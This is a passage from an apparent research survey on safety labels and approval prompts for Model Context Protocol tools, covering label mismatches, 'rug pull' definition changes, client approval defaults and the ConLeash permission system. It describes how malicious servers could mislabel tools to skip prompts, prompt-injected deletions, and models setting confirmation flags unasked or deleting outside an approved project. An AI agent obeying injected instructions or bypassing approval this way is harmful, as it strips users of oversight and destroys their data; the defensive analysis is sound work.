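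Honest authors also make mistakes, and Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of these mistakes. For each tool in a Python server, their checker follows the code through up to three levels of helper functions and notes calls that access files, secrets or the network. It then gives the tool's description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks in separate prompts whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt asks the model to weigh the reasons for each.

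The researchers needed both questions because the wording of a question could bias the model toward or away from reporting a mismatch. On 400 pairs that people had also judged, the first question alone found 47% of the real mismatches. The second alone found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

The second figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because half of the 400 pairs came from tools the checker had flagged, although it flags only about one tool in nine. Among the 200 pairs it had passed as consistent, people found 5 mismatches. If it missed the same share of all the tools it passed, roughly 13% of the tools it could assess would have mismatches, compared with the 11.2% it reported. The 9.93% given earlier is lower because its total includes tools with no usable description. Five cases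 are too few for a reliable estimate, but the checker seems to undercount mismatches.

The mismatches cluster. 35% of the servers had at least one, while 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60% of all cases. Some would cause trouble for a client that relied on the description:

- One tool's description promises an explicit confirmation before it submits an order to an exchange. The code submits the order at once.
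- A tool for extracting text from documents also writes intermediate files to disk.
- A tool that supposedly converts PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service.

A server's description can misstate what a tool does without anyone intending harm. A developer may describe a planned confirmation step and never build it, or add an upload without updating the description. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers, found that descriptions often misrepresent or omit important behavior.

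The study by Shi and colleagues did not examine annotations, and its overall mismatch rate is a poor estimate of how many annotations are false. The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, is a description that promises more than the code does. A search tool that doesn't search the cloud as advertised may still be read-only. Undeclared side effects, which matter more for labels, make up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of the tools the checker could assess. Even these include heavy resource use and data leaks, which don't contradict `readOnlyHint`. Still, a developer who forgets to update a tool's description could just as easily forget to update an annotation.

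Yao and colleagues come closer to counting false safe labels. Under their policy of requesting approval unless a tool has a safe label, 5.4% of pairings of an application with a destructive tool would still run without approval, because the tool declares itself read-only or non-destructive and its server doesn't request approval either. Adding the destructive tools that their software had failed to flag raises the figure to at least 10.6% across a wider group of 41 clients and development kits. But their definition of "destructive" includes sending messages, so an email tool truthfully labeled non-destructive counts as one of their dangerous cases. The figure is best read as the share of consequential tools that a client would miss by believing safe labels, either because the label is wrong or because the vocabulary is too narrow.

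### Trust by installation

The user has normally chosen to install the server, and may have given it a password or access to an account. Asking again before each call can look like second-guessing that decision. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat installation as the signal of trust and draw no further distinctions.

In some settings, a client can reasonably trust a server's labels. A company that writes its own servers and runs them behind its own login knows who set the labels and can correct a wrong one. The first step of the argument is not a problem here, because the label's author and the client's owner belong to the same organisation. The company has no reason to suspect a lie, although mistakes remain possible. According to the post, a client can therefore base its policy on annotations from such servers.

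Someone who installs an unfamiliar notes server has decided only to let an agent work with their notes, which may include deleting some of them. They have not checked whether `get_report` only reads, and the usual signs of quality would not help them much. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's popularity on GitHub and the number of security weaknesses his scanner detected, though popular servers did somewhat better after he accounted for the size and age of the code. A true label requires both competence and honesty from the server's developer, and this result mostly concerns competence, because the scanner looked for weaknesses such as missing authentication.

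### Definitions that change after approval

A server can also change after it is installed. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) used the term "rug pull" for when a malicious server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. A label could become misleading in a similar way. A server might label `get_report` accurately until users trust it, then change the code and keep the label.

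*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, includes the lack of any built-in way for a client to verify that an approved tool is unchanged. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, argues that this mainly affects remote servers, whose operators can return a new definition at any time without triggering a new approval. Totten's company sells a gateway that sits between clients and servers, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the protocol does allow such changes. He overstates the contrast with local servers, whose definitions he says change only when the user changes them. As *MCP-38* notes, a server can load code while it runs, so its behavior can change even if the installed package does not.

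To find out how often servers change, Kraishan collected the whole official registry in August 2026. Of its 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. He compared each version of these servers with the next in the three fields that the registry tracks: the server's description, its software packages and its remote addresses. At least one field changed on 51.1% of these servers, and 40.6% had what he calls a silent change, where the meaning or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. He also found that 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name.

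The figure for silent changes overstates the risk because it includes every rewritten description, even if the author only fixed the wording, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. The 370 moves are a more relevant concern for clients. Kraishan doesn't claim they were malicious and expects most to be routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover.

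He also reports that, among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That does not follow, because the time is measured from the server's first publication, and someone who installs it six months later does so after the first burst of corrections. Later changes still matter to that user, and the median gap between changed versions was one day.

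The census could not measure changes to labels, because the registry does not record tool definitions. Its rates could be higher or lower than the rate at which labels change, because a new package version may leave every annotation as it was, while a remote server can change its annotations without publishing anything in the registry. The census does show that a user's approval of a server's name can remain in place after the facts the user relied on have changed.

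A client can store the definition that the user approved, compare it with each new one, and apply the rule about scrutiny to any changed label. If `get_report` goes from read-only to destructive, the client should start asking for approval at once, since a false alarm does little harm. If it goes from destructive to read-only, the client should keep asking until it has a reason to stop other than the new label. The client makes this comparison only when it fetches the tool list again, so a cached copy can delay it.

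The comparison also misses the honest author's outdated label on `get_report`, because the code has changed but the definition hasn't.

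## What clients do with the labels by default

If a user doesn't change a client's settings, the client's default policy determines which tool calls the user sees. Yao and colleagues traced the default policies of 41 open-source clients and found four kinds.

| Default policy | What happens to an ordinary tool call | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | The client shows an approval prompt, with a few fixed exceptions | 7 |
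| Decide from annotations | The server's labels determine whether the client shows a prompt | 1 (Codex CLI) |
| Let a model decide | A language model classifies the call | 1 (Qwen Code) |
| Ask about nothing | The call runs | 32 |

The 41 clients are 25 applications (coding agents, chat programs and workflow platforms) and 16 development kits that programmers use to build their own agents. The researchers favored the projects with the most GitHub stars in each category. An AI coding agent traced a tool call through each client's source code, assuming a fresh interactive installation or, for a kit, the shortest documented use. An agent from a different vendor repeated the work on 20 clients and reached the same outcome for all of them.

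Coding tools are much more likely to have a check by default. Of the 11 applications that run in a terminal or a code editor, 8, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, have a prompt or a classifier by default. Of the other 14, which include LibreChat, Goose, n8n and Dify, only Jan has either.

By default, none of the 16 kits prompts the user for approval before a tool call. This is less alarming in a kit than in an application, because the programmer who uses the kit can add a prompt. Seven kits have an approval option that is off by default, five have a general hook that runs before each call, and four have neither. Some developers leave prompts out on purpose. According to the Model Context Protocol post on annotations, people who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

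### A larger count of approval steps

In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied 1,723 client applications on GitHub and found an approval step in 37.2% of those they could classify. They gave a language model up to 20 relevant files from each project and asked whether the code clearly showed a step that blocks a tool call until the user answers. When they checked 30 random projects by hand, the model's classifications were 96.5% accurate across all the features in the study.

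Majeed and colleagues asked whether an approval step exists in the code, while Yao and colleagues asked whether a call passes through one in a fresh installation. Majeed and colleagues cite the chat program 5ire as an application that asks for confirmation and lets the user choose "always", "never" or "only once". Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two teams may have read different versions, but a prompt that is off by default would also explain the disagreement.

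The share of these applications that prompt by default is therefore probably below 37.2%. In the smaller study, 8 of the 25 applications (32%) have a prompt governed by fixed rules. The two figures are close, but neither can be used to confirm the other because the studies cover different kinds of projects. The smaller study chose popular projects, while the larger one included any project with at least ten stars, and almost a third of its projects are developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants for end users.

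A more common control, found in 77.2% of the applications, is a list of servers or tools that the user can switch on or off in advance. The user can keep `delete_note` away from the model by switching it off. But once the tool is enabled, the list allows deletions planted by an attacker as well as those the user requested. One application in five has neither a list nor an approval step.

### Codex CLI's rule

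Yao and colleagues worked out the default rule of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, from its source code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that a destructive label always takes precedence. Together they give this procedure:

1. If the server declares the tool destructive, ask the user, even if the server also declares it read-only.
2. Otherwise, if the server declares the tool read-only, run the call.
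3. Otherwise, if the server declares the tool both non-destructive and closed-world, run the call.
4. Otherwise, ask the user.

Applied to the notes server, the rule gives these results:

| Tool | Label | Deciding step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | Read-only (true) | 2 | Runs |
| `delete_note` | Destructive (true) | 1 | Asks |
| `delete_note` | None | 4 | Asks |
| `get_report`, which now overwrites a saved report | Destructive (true) | 1 | Asks |
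| `get_report`, which now overwrites a saved report | Read-only (out of date) | 2 | Runs and overwrites the report |
| `get_report`, which sends a copy to a stranger | Read-only (a lie) | 2 | Runs and leaks the notes |
| `delete_note` | Non-destructive and closed-world (a lie) | 3 | Runs and deletes the note |

When labels are accurate and up to date, the rule prompts for the right tools. It also prompts for a tool that sends email, even if the tool is correctly labeled non-destructive, because it reaches outside systems and fails step 3.

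Steps 2 and 3 let a server remove a prompt that the user would have seen if the server had declared nothing. Step 1 gives the destructive label precedence, but that offers little protection because a malicious author won't declare the tool destructive. Codex CLI also has a sandbox, but OpenAI describes it as a limit on the commands the model writes. The sandbox cannot control what a remote `get_report` server does with text it has already received.

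OpenAI added an optional mode called `writes` in July 2026. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on his Codex blog, explains that this mode skips the prompt only for tools labeled read-only, which removes step 3. It asks before every other call, whereas the standard mode can remember an approval for the rest of a session. The false label on `delete_note` in the last row of the table would no longer avoid the prompt, but whoever wrote it could change it to "read-only" and avoid the prompt at step 2.

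Other settings use labels only to restrict tools. According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a user can block all of an app's tools that are labeled destructive, or all that are labeled open-world. A false label does little harm here, but a malicious server can get around these settings by leaving the label off.

By default, the user answers Codex's prompts, although OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option to send them to another model. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex refused calls that required an answer when it ran without an interactive user. Crush approves such calls automatically in that situation, according to its source code.

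### VS Code and the read-only exemption

VS Code asks the user before running ordinary tools, but not those marked read-only, so the leaking `get_report` would run without a prompt there too. `delete_note` would still trigger a prompt if its author labeled it non-destructive, because read-only is the only label VS Code exempts. VS Code also skips the prompt for servers that run in a sandbox, which is a better reason to skip it because a server cannot sandbox itself by changing a label.

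The Model Context Protocol post calls confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations, but even this use is rare among the 41 clients. Yao and colleagues found that a destructive label made no difference in 39 of them, all except Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Some of the 39 would have prompted without the label, and the rest ignore it. The post reported in March 2026 that no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so users could not take the label into account either.

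### Confirmation on the server's side

A server can ask the user to confirm a tool call even if the client doesn't. To measure how often servers do this, Yao and colleagues started with the registry's 17,554 public repositories written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, excluding archived projects and copies of other projects. They selected the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest, and analyzed the code without running it. They used software to extract 16,711 tools and flag 1,995 as possibly destructive, mostly by their names, labels and descriptions.

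They then studied a sample of 366 flagged tools more closely. Two language models from different companies independently judged whether each tool was destructive and what confirmation it required, and a third model settled disagreements. The team defined a destructive tool as one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By that definition, 269 of the 366 were destructive.

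Two people checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of them. They also agreed on whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labeled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Some of the 269 tools are therefore milder than the word "destructive" suggests.

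To estimate shares for the whole registry, the researchers weighted each tool according to its chance of selection, so each randomly drawn repository represents about 22 repositories. They also corrected for destructive tools that the software had failed to flag, using 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full.

| Confirmation by the server | How `delete_note` would behave | Share of destructive tools |
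|---|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | It deletes at once | 70% |
| Destructive label only | It deletes at once, but carries a warning | 20% |
| A flag the model can set | It deletes when the call includes `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| Elicitation, fail-open | It asks the user if the client can relay the question, and otherwise deletes | 0.2% |
| A person's answer, fail-closed | It refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

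An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The share with neither a confirmation nor a warning label is much less certain, with an interval from 43% to 88%, because a few repositories with many tools have a large effect on the estimate.

Elicitation is rare, and most servers that use it don't require an answer. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention it, and the researchers read all 36. In 19 of these, a total of 168 tools elicit by default before a destructive action. If the client cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools block the action, 30 go ahead, and 100 rely instead on a flag that the model can set.

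One of these servers has a tool that drops an entire database. It uses elicitation to ask the user for confirmation, but if the client doesn't support elicitation, it drops the database without asking. Cline and LibreChat neither show elicitations nor prompt before MCP calls in their default setup, so a user who connects this server to either one is never asked. Of the 32 clients without an approval step, 26 don't show elicitations by default.

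### Live runs

To check their reading of the code, Yao and colleagues connected seven clients to a test server and asked each to delete a note. The coding agent opencode and four development kits deleted it without asking the user for confirmation, even though the tool was labeled destructive. When the server required a confirmation flag, the model supplied it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. The same model never carried out the injected deletion in the experiment described earlier, so its resistance to planted instructions did not make it more likely to check with the user.

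A version of the server that required a person's answer before deleting anything prevented the deletion, but usually because the client could not show the question. The live results matched the source code, except that the released version of opencode lacked the elicitation support found in its code.

In the injection experiment, the development kit mattered much less than the model. With the four susceptible models, each kit carried out 105 to 126 injected deletions in 240 runs, while the totals for individual models ranged from 10 to 215.

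### Combining clients and servers

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the client and the server. Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each client and worked out what would happen under default settings. If the client prompts, the user is asked. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the server requests confirmation itself and whether the client can relay that elicitation to the user.

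| Outcome | Pairs with the 25 applications | Pairs with all 41 clients |
|---|---|---|
| The client prompts | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| A classifier decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The server asks the user | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| The call runs without approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

These figures count pairs, so an application with a million users has the same weight as one with a thousand. They also depend heavily on which clients the researchers included, because servers intervene so rarely that the unapproved share is close to the share of clients without an approval step. That share is 64% for the applications and 78% for all 41 clients.

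With honest servers, the label-based exemptions in Codex CLI and VS Code let through very few destructive tools in this sample. Codex CLI and the seven applications that prompt make up 32.0% of the 25 applications, and their prompts cover nearly the same share of the pairs, 31.9%.

The researchers also coded seven closed-source applications from their documentation: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop. Adding them lowers the unapproved share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%. Both shares equal about 15.2 applications (60.7% of 25 and 47.5% of 32), so the seven additions contribute almost no unapproved pairs. According to their documentation, these products check nearly every destructive call in some way. The check may be a classifier instead of a prompt, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default. The study does not include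 ChatGPT.

### What different defaults would change

Yao and colleagues recalculated the applications' results under three hypothetical changes. The last column covers tools that their software flagged but that were not destructive.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless flagged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays elicitations | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
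| Every application prompts unless the tool has a safe label | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying elicitations achieves little because few servers send them. Requiring every destructive tool to get a person's approval would prevent all unapproved calls, but most applications cannot show the server's question, so most calls would fail. Some would fail even after the user had approved them in the client, because the server cannot see that approval. The researchers propose that clients declare to servers that they obtain human approval, so that a server needs to refuse only when nobody has asked the user. The server would then have to trust the client's declaration, as clients now have to trust servers' labels.

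Prompting unless a tool has a safe label closes most of the gap but produces many more prompts about harmless tools. The remaining 5.4% covers only tools that the researchers' software flagged. When the destructive tools the software missed are included, the figure across all 41 clients is at least 10.6%. It could be higher because the researchers assumed that tools the software never extracted have no labels and would trigger a prompt.

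Exempting only tools labeled read-only from confirmation, as VS Code does, would catch destructive tools wrongly labeled non-destructive, but it would add even more prompts.

### When the server is malicious

The study's 5.4% figure depends on its assumption that servers are honest. A malicious author can label every tool safe, which puts the whole server in the group that runs without a prompt.

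The proposed default would give weaker protection against such a server in some applications. Today the server can avoid an approval prompt in 18 of the 25 applications. Sixteen of these never prompt, and the other two, Codex CLI and VS Code, skip the prompt if the tool is labelled read-only. Six others prompt whatever the label, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to its classifier. If all 25 adopted the label-based policy, the server could avoid the prompt in all of them.

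The policy would therefore improve a client that now asks about nothing but weaken one that asks before every call. If only the 16 applications without an approval step adopted it, the unapproved share for honest servers' flagged tools would still be no more than 5.4%. A malicious server could avoid approval by mislabeling its tools, but only in the same 18 applications as today, because those would rely on labels that it writes.

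## Classifying calls with rules the client controls

To skip some prompts without relying on the server's labels, a client has to classify each call itself. It can use fixed rules, a language model or both. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a user can read them, but they can only use information the client has.

### What the client can see

| What the client sees | Who writes it | When it arrives |
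|---|---|---|
| Name, description, schema and annotations | The server | Before any call |
| Arguments | The model, following the server's schema | Before the call leaves |
| The server's address, or the command that starts it | Whoever configured the client | Before any call |
| The user's request and earlier approvals | The user | Before the call leaves |
| Returned text | The server, which may be passing on other people's text | After the call |

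The server influences the arguments, because its schema and earlier results shape what the model writes. But the client has the exact values before sending them, and it can check them regardless of why the model wrote them.

The client can also identify which server will receive the call, but it has less information about where the data goes next. An email tool may have an argument called `recipient`, but the server controls where the message is sent. The client can therefore classify a call by the data it sends and the server that receives it, but not by what a remote server then does.

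Suppose the model calls `get_report` with the topic "budget". One remote server returns a summary of the budget notes. Another returns the same summary and deletes the notes. The definition, argument, address and returned text are identical, so any rule that uses only these must prompt for both calls or for neither. A more capable model given the same information could not distinguish them either. The client could call `list_notes` afterwards to check, but the same server supplies that list, and any deletion would already have happened.

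In a similar made-up example from Shi and colleagues, a tool is described as searching local files by name, but its code deletes the named file. Reading the code would reveal this, but some operators of remote servers don't publish their code. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official registry (16.0%) listed a remote address but neither a package nor a source repository. Even when there is a public repository, the client cannot tell whether the operator runs that code.

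A malicious operator who stores the user's notes can delete them without waiting for a call, so client rules can protect only data the operator does not yet have. If an honest operator's `get_report` tool has an undeclared side effect, the call itself causes the damage, and the client has no evidence of the side effect beforehand.

### Names and verbs

The simplest rule looks for alarming words in the tool's name. The software that Yao and colleagues used to find destructive tools in source code works partly this way. It flags a tool if any of these conditions holds:

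- The name contains a verb such as "delete", "drop", "send", "transfer", "execute" or "deploy", and does not start with a reading verb such as "get" or "list".
- The server declares the tool destructive and does not also declare it read-only.
- The description says that the action is permanent or that nobody can undo it.
- The code that handles the call includes a confirmation step.

On the notes server, the name rule flags `delete_note` and passes `list_notes`. It also passes `get_report`, even if the code overwrites a report or deletes the notes.

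Tool names are a weak guide to risk even when nobody intends to deceive. To see what their software had missed, Yao and colleagues randomly chose 40 of their 1,000 repositories and had two language models list every tool. Of the 1,519 tools listed, 319 were destructive, and the software had missed 265 of those (83%).

That headline figure understates how well a client using the same rules would do. In 131 of the 265 cases, the software never found the tool in the source code, so the rules could not classify it. A client would not have this problem because the server sends it the finished list of tools. A fairer comparison uses only the 188 destructive tools that the software did extract, of which the rules flagged 54 (29%) and missed 71%.

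A client's result could be higher or lower than 29%. It has no access to confirmation code, so it would miss any tool flagged only because of that code. But 60 of the 265 missed tools had a destructive annotation and no other safeguard. A client would receive that annotation directly, even where the software had failed to find the tool or trace the label through the code. The sample is small, and its definition of "destructive" includes some actions that human reviewers considered reversible. Still, a client that auto-approved everything these rules didn't flag would let many consequential calls through, even on honest servers.

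Keyword matching looks much better in a test from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Three people labeled 120 tools by the actions the tools perform, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Matching keywords in a tool's name or description gave the same main action as the people did for 78.3% of the tools, but the same full set of actions for only 43.3%.

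The two results measure different things. Yan's figure covers all kinds of tools, including read-only ones, while the 29% covers only destructive tools. Yan's labelers also saw only each tool's name, description and schema. If a description concealed a deletion, both the labelers and the keyword rule would miss it, which would count as agreement. The models in the audit by Yao and colleagues read the code, so a concealed deletion counted as a miss.

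### Estimating risk from the rest of the metadata

A tool's description and schema contain clues other than verbs. A parameter called `url` suggests that the tool fetches pages, and one called `query` suggests that it queries a database. Several systems use a language model or weighted rules to estimate risk from such clues.

*RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control, uses a model to classify each tool as "read", "write" or "execute" from its name, description and parameters. "Execute" here means contact with an outside party. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a scanner that adds up weighted evidence for each capability and converts the total to a level from low to critical. One part of the scanner matches keywords in descriptions. Other parts analyze source code or run the server in a container, so they are better suited to inspecting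 a server before installation than to deciding on each call.

Yan measured how errors in such estimates would affect a user's rules. Claude Sonnet 5 classified each tool's main action from its metadata and agreed with the human labelers on 90.0% of the 120 tools. Yan then simulated a user who forbids one category of action at a time. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

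Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share that ran unreviewed from 14% to 11%, but it raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model made the remaining errors confidently. It was also inconsistent. When it classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels in different runs. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

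SpellSmith, which Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, looks for weaknesses in honest servers. The danger is that a server will pass text from an attacker into a sensitive operation, such as a command or a database query. For a tool that converts web pages to text, SpellSmith would proceed roughly as follows:

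1. It infers from the name, description and schema that the tool has network access, that the `url` argument may come from an attacker, and that the server might therefore fetch a private internal page.
2. It adds this risk and a usage policy to the description the model reads.
3. When the model proposes a call, SpellSmith asks it to reconsider the user's intent, the tool and the arguments before the call goes ahead.

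The researchers tried 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Text added to the description | Without reconsideration | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| A general warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| A warning about the wrong weakness | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| SpellSmith's own estimate | 9.09% | 0.13% |

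SpellSmith's estimate did best, but a warning about the wrong weakness did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model cautious rather than from identifying the right risk. Shi, Fu and colleagues' two measures both count successful attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls a more cautious model refuses.

Zhang and colleagues use metadata to answer a narrower question, whether a tool can bring an outsider's text into the model's input. This is useful to a client when the server has omitted `openWorldHint`. Their program, MCPSEC, uses a model to guess how the tool might work and trace where outside text could enter. Of 177 tools from 20 popular servers, it flagged 143, including 94 of the 95 that the researchers had confirmed to be vulnerable to prompt injection. But a rule that flagged every tool would have caught all 95. The researchers could not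 safely test every tool, so it is unclear how many of the other 49 flags were false alarms.

All these estimates depend on text the server writes. Shi, Fu and colleagues assume the server can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues assume the metadata is truthful and exclude malicious servers. Yan treats the metadata as untrusted but did not test misleading names or descriptions.

Such estimates therefore help mainly with honest servers with blank annotations. An estimate based on the server's own text, like an untrusted label, can justify adding a prompt but not removing one.

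### Judging the arguments

The risk of a tool call often depends on its arguments. For example, a file-reading tool is harmless when it reads the project's source code, but risky when it reads a file of passwords. A rule based only on the tool's name has to treat both calls the same way, but a client that checks the path can allow the first and ask for approval before the second.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies when an agent running on a small model should hand a step to a larger one, ranks the risk of tool calls by how reversible they are and how much they affect. The same tool can be in the lowest tier for a narrow read and in a higher tier when the arguments widen its reach. The paper offers this scale for annotating research data, not as a security standard.

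Some deployed clients already do limited checks on arguments. Yao and colleagues found that LobeHub, a chat program that otherwise runs calls without asking, prompts for shell commands on a blacklist and for paths to credential files. An ordinary call to `delete_note` matches neither check, so it runs without a prompt. A blacklist lets through anything its author did not think of. Listing the folders the agent may read and asking about the rest produces more prompts, but fewer risky calls run unnoticed.

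The client can also use a call's arguments to separate risky uses of a broad tool from safe ones. For the database tool `execute_sql`, it can examine the query and ask for approval before running one that deletes a table, but not before running one that counts rows. Unlike the proposed `tools/resolve` request, this check doesn't send the query to the server before anyone has approved it. A query that appears only to read data can call a stored function that changes it, so the client should ask before running a query that calls any function it does not recognize.

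A client that checks a call's arguments still relies partly on the server's text. A path identifies the file a call concerns, but the client has to infer from the tool's name or description whether the server will read or delete that file. Rules about disclosure avoid this problem, because a password in the arguments reaches the server whatever the tool is supposed to do with it, unless a rule stops the call. The client still has to recognize the secret, which is harder if the model has reworded or compressed it.

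### ConLeash: approvals with limits

Writing rules for every path and recipient in advance would be tedious, so ConLeash builds them from the user's answers to approval prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as client-side software that sits between the client and its servers. It is meant to fix a problem with "always allow" buttons, which permit a tool regardless of its arguments. A user who always allows a file-search tool while working on sales documents has also allowed it to search their home directory.

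ConLeash first converts each call into a consent boundary, a short summary with four parts:

| Part | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Where the data comes from | An exact file, its parent folder, anywhere on the machine, the internal network, the internet, or the model's own context |
| Where the data goes | The same list |
| Sensitivity | Untainted (ordinary) or tainted (sensitive) |
| Effects | Any of read, write, delete, execute and start a process |

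It then compares boundaries using a risk lattice, an ordering from narrow permissions to broad ones. For locations, the ordering is

exact ⊑ parent ⊑ local, and intnet ⊑ extnet

where ⊑ means "is no broader than", "intnet" is the internal network and "extnet" is the internet. The model's context is separate from both chains. For sensitivity and effects, a set of values is no broader than another if the second contains everything in the first. Permission to read and write therefore covers reading alone.

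Let a call have source i, destination o, sensitivity t and effects E, and let a rule have i′, o′, t′ and E′. The rule covers the call if

i ⊑ i′ and o ⊑ o′ and t ⊆ t′ and E ⊆ E′

All four conditions must hold. Broad permission for one part never makes up for missing permission for another, so a user who lets the agent read anywhere on the machine hasn't allowed it to delete any files.

The decision then takes these steps:

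1. If the call violates an invariant, a prohibition the user has stated in ordinary language, ConLeash blocks it. No later approval can override an invariant.
2. Otherwise, ConLeash finds the saved rules that cover the call and keeps the most specific ones.
3. If those rules agree, it follows them. If they conflict, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user.
4. It offers the user several scopes for the answer, such as this file, this folder or the whole project.
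5. It saves the chosen scope as a new rule and applies it to later calls.

Suppose an agent asks to read `/project/src/main.py`, and the user chooses to always allow ordinary reads in that folder. The new rule permits untainted data to go from `/project/src/` to the model's context, with "read" as the only effect. The user has also set an invariant against sending sensitive data to the internet. Later calls then turn out as follows:

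| Later call | Comparison with the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `utils.py` in the same folder | All four parts fit | Runs |
| Read a file of passwords in the same folder | The data is tainted | Asks |
| Delete `old.py` in the same folder | The effect is "delete" | Asks |
| Read a diary elsewhere on the machine | The source is too broad | Asks |
| Email the passwords to an outside address | The call violates the invariant | Blocked |

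The ordering of networks is open to question. The internal network counts as narrower than the internet, so permission to read public web pages also covers internal ones unless the user has limited the rule to particular addresses. Internal pages can be more sensitive than public ones, and SpellSmith treats access to them as an attack. A client could keep the two networks separate in the lattice, but this would add some prompts.

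The comparison is deterministic, but a language model produces the boundary it uses. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the server's tool definition and the arguments, then proposes the four values. Software checks that each value is on the permitted list but cannot check that it is correct. If the server describes `get_report` as a tool that only reads, but its code deletes notes, the model will probably record "read", and an earlier approval for reading may cover the deletion. Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers and acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the model's summaries.

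### How well ConLeash performs

Li and colleagues built ConsentBench because they found no existing benchmark that tested this problem. It has 984 sequences of tool calls, totaling 3,538 steps, based on 13 real servers. Some sequences stay within what the user had already approved, while others cross a boundary or break an invariant. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of steps. It auto-approved 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a prompt or a block.

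Errors add up over a session. ConLeash got every step right in 82.6% of sequences that used several servers. Comparing boundaries took 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the model that prepared the summaries took 4.69 seconds. The researchers suggest caching the results, which would help less when the arguments keep changing.

A language model wrote the benchmark's sequences from the servers' tool schemas, and the researchers reviewed them. They obtained the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure. A high score therefore shows that the language model usually produces the summaries the procedure requires, but not that people would draw the boundaries in the same places.

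The team also replayed 50 real VS Code Copilot sessions from six developers. The researchers labeled 291 of the 1,435 tool calls in those sessions as boundary crossings.

| Method | Boundary crossings caught |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 2.1% |
| ConLeash | 95.5% |

These baselines are easy to beat. "Always allow" never asks again, so it must score zero. Auto mode has a model judge whether a call is dangerous in itself, but many crossings, which are calls outside what the user has already approved, are harmless. Li and colleagues accept that auto mode addresses a different problem. A prompt before every call would catch all 291 crossings, so the comparison also needs the number of unnecessary prompts, which they don't report for these sessions. Rules about arguments would have been closer competitors, but none of the baselines used them.

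One of the missed crossings shows why the approach is still worthwhile. An agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Auto mode approved the deletion as a local file operation, but ConLeash detected that the user had approved work only in the first project.

### What users do with the rules

A rule that sends a call to the user protects only if the user decides well. Li and colleagues had 16 people try ConLeash and a conventional prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow". Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the conventional prompt. The lasting permissions in ConLeash had limits, and they let it approve 41.9% of calls automatically. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

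Participants could also write their own invariants. ConLeash translated and enforced 45 of the 48 they wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

The participants may have been unusually careful because a researcher was watching each session over a video call. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, yet they rarely chose it in the conventional interface. The reported results cover permissions and opinions, not how many harmful calls the participants stopped.

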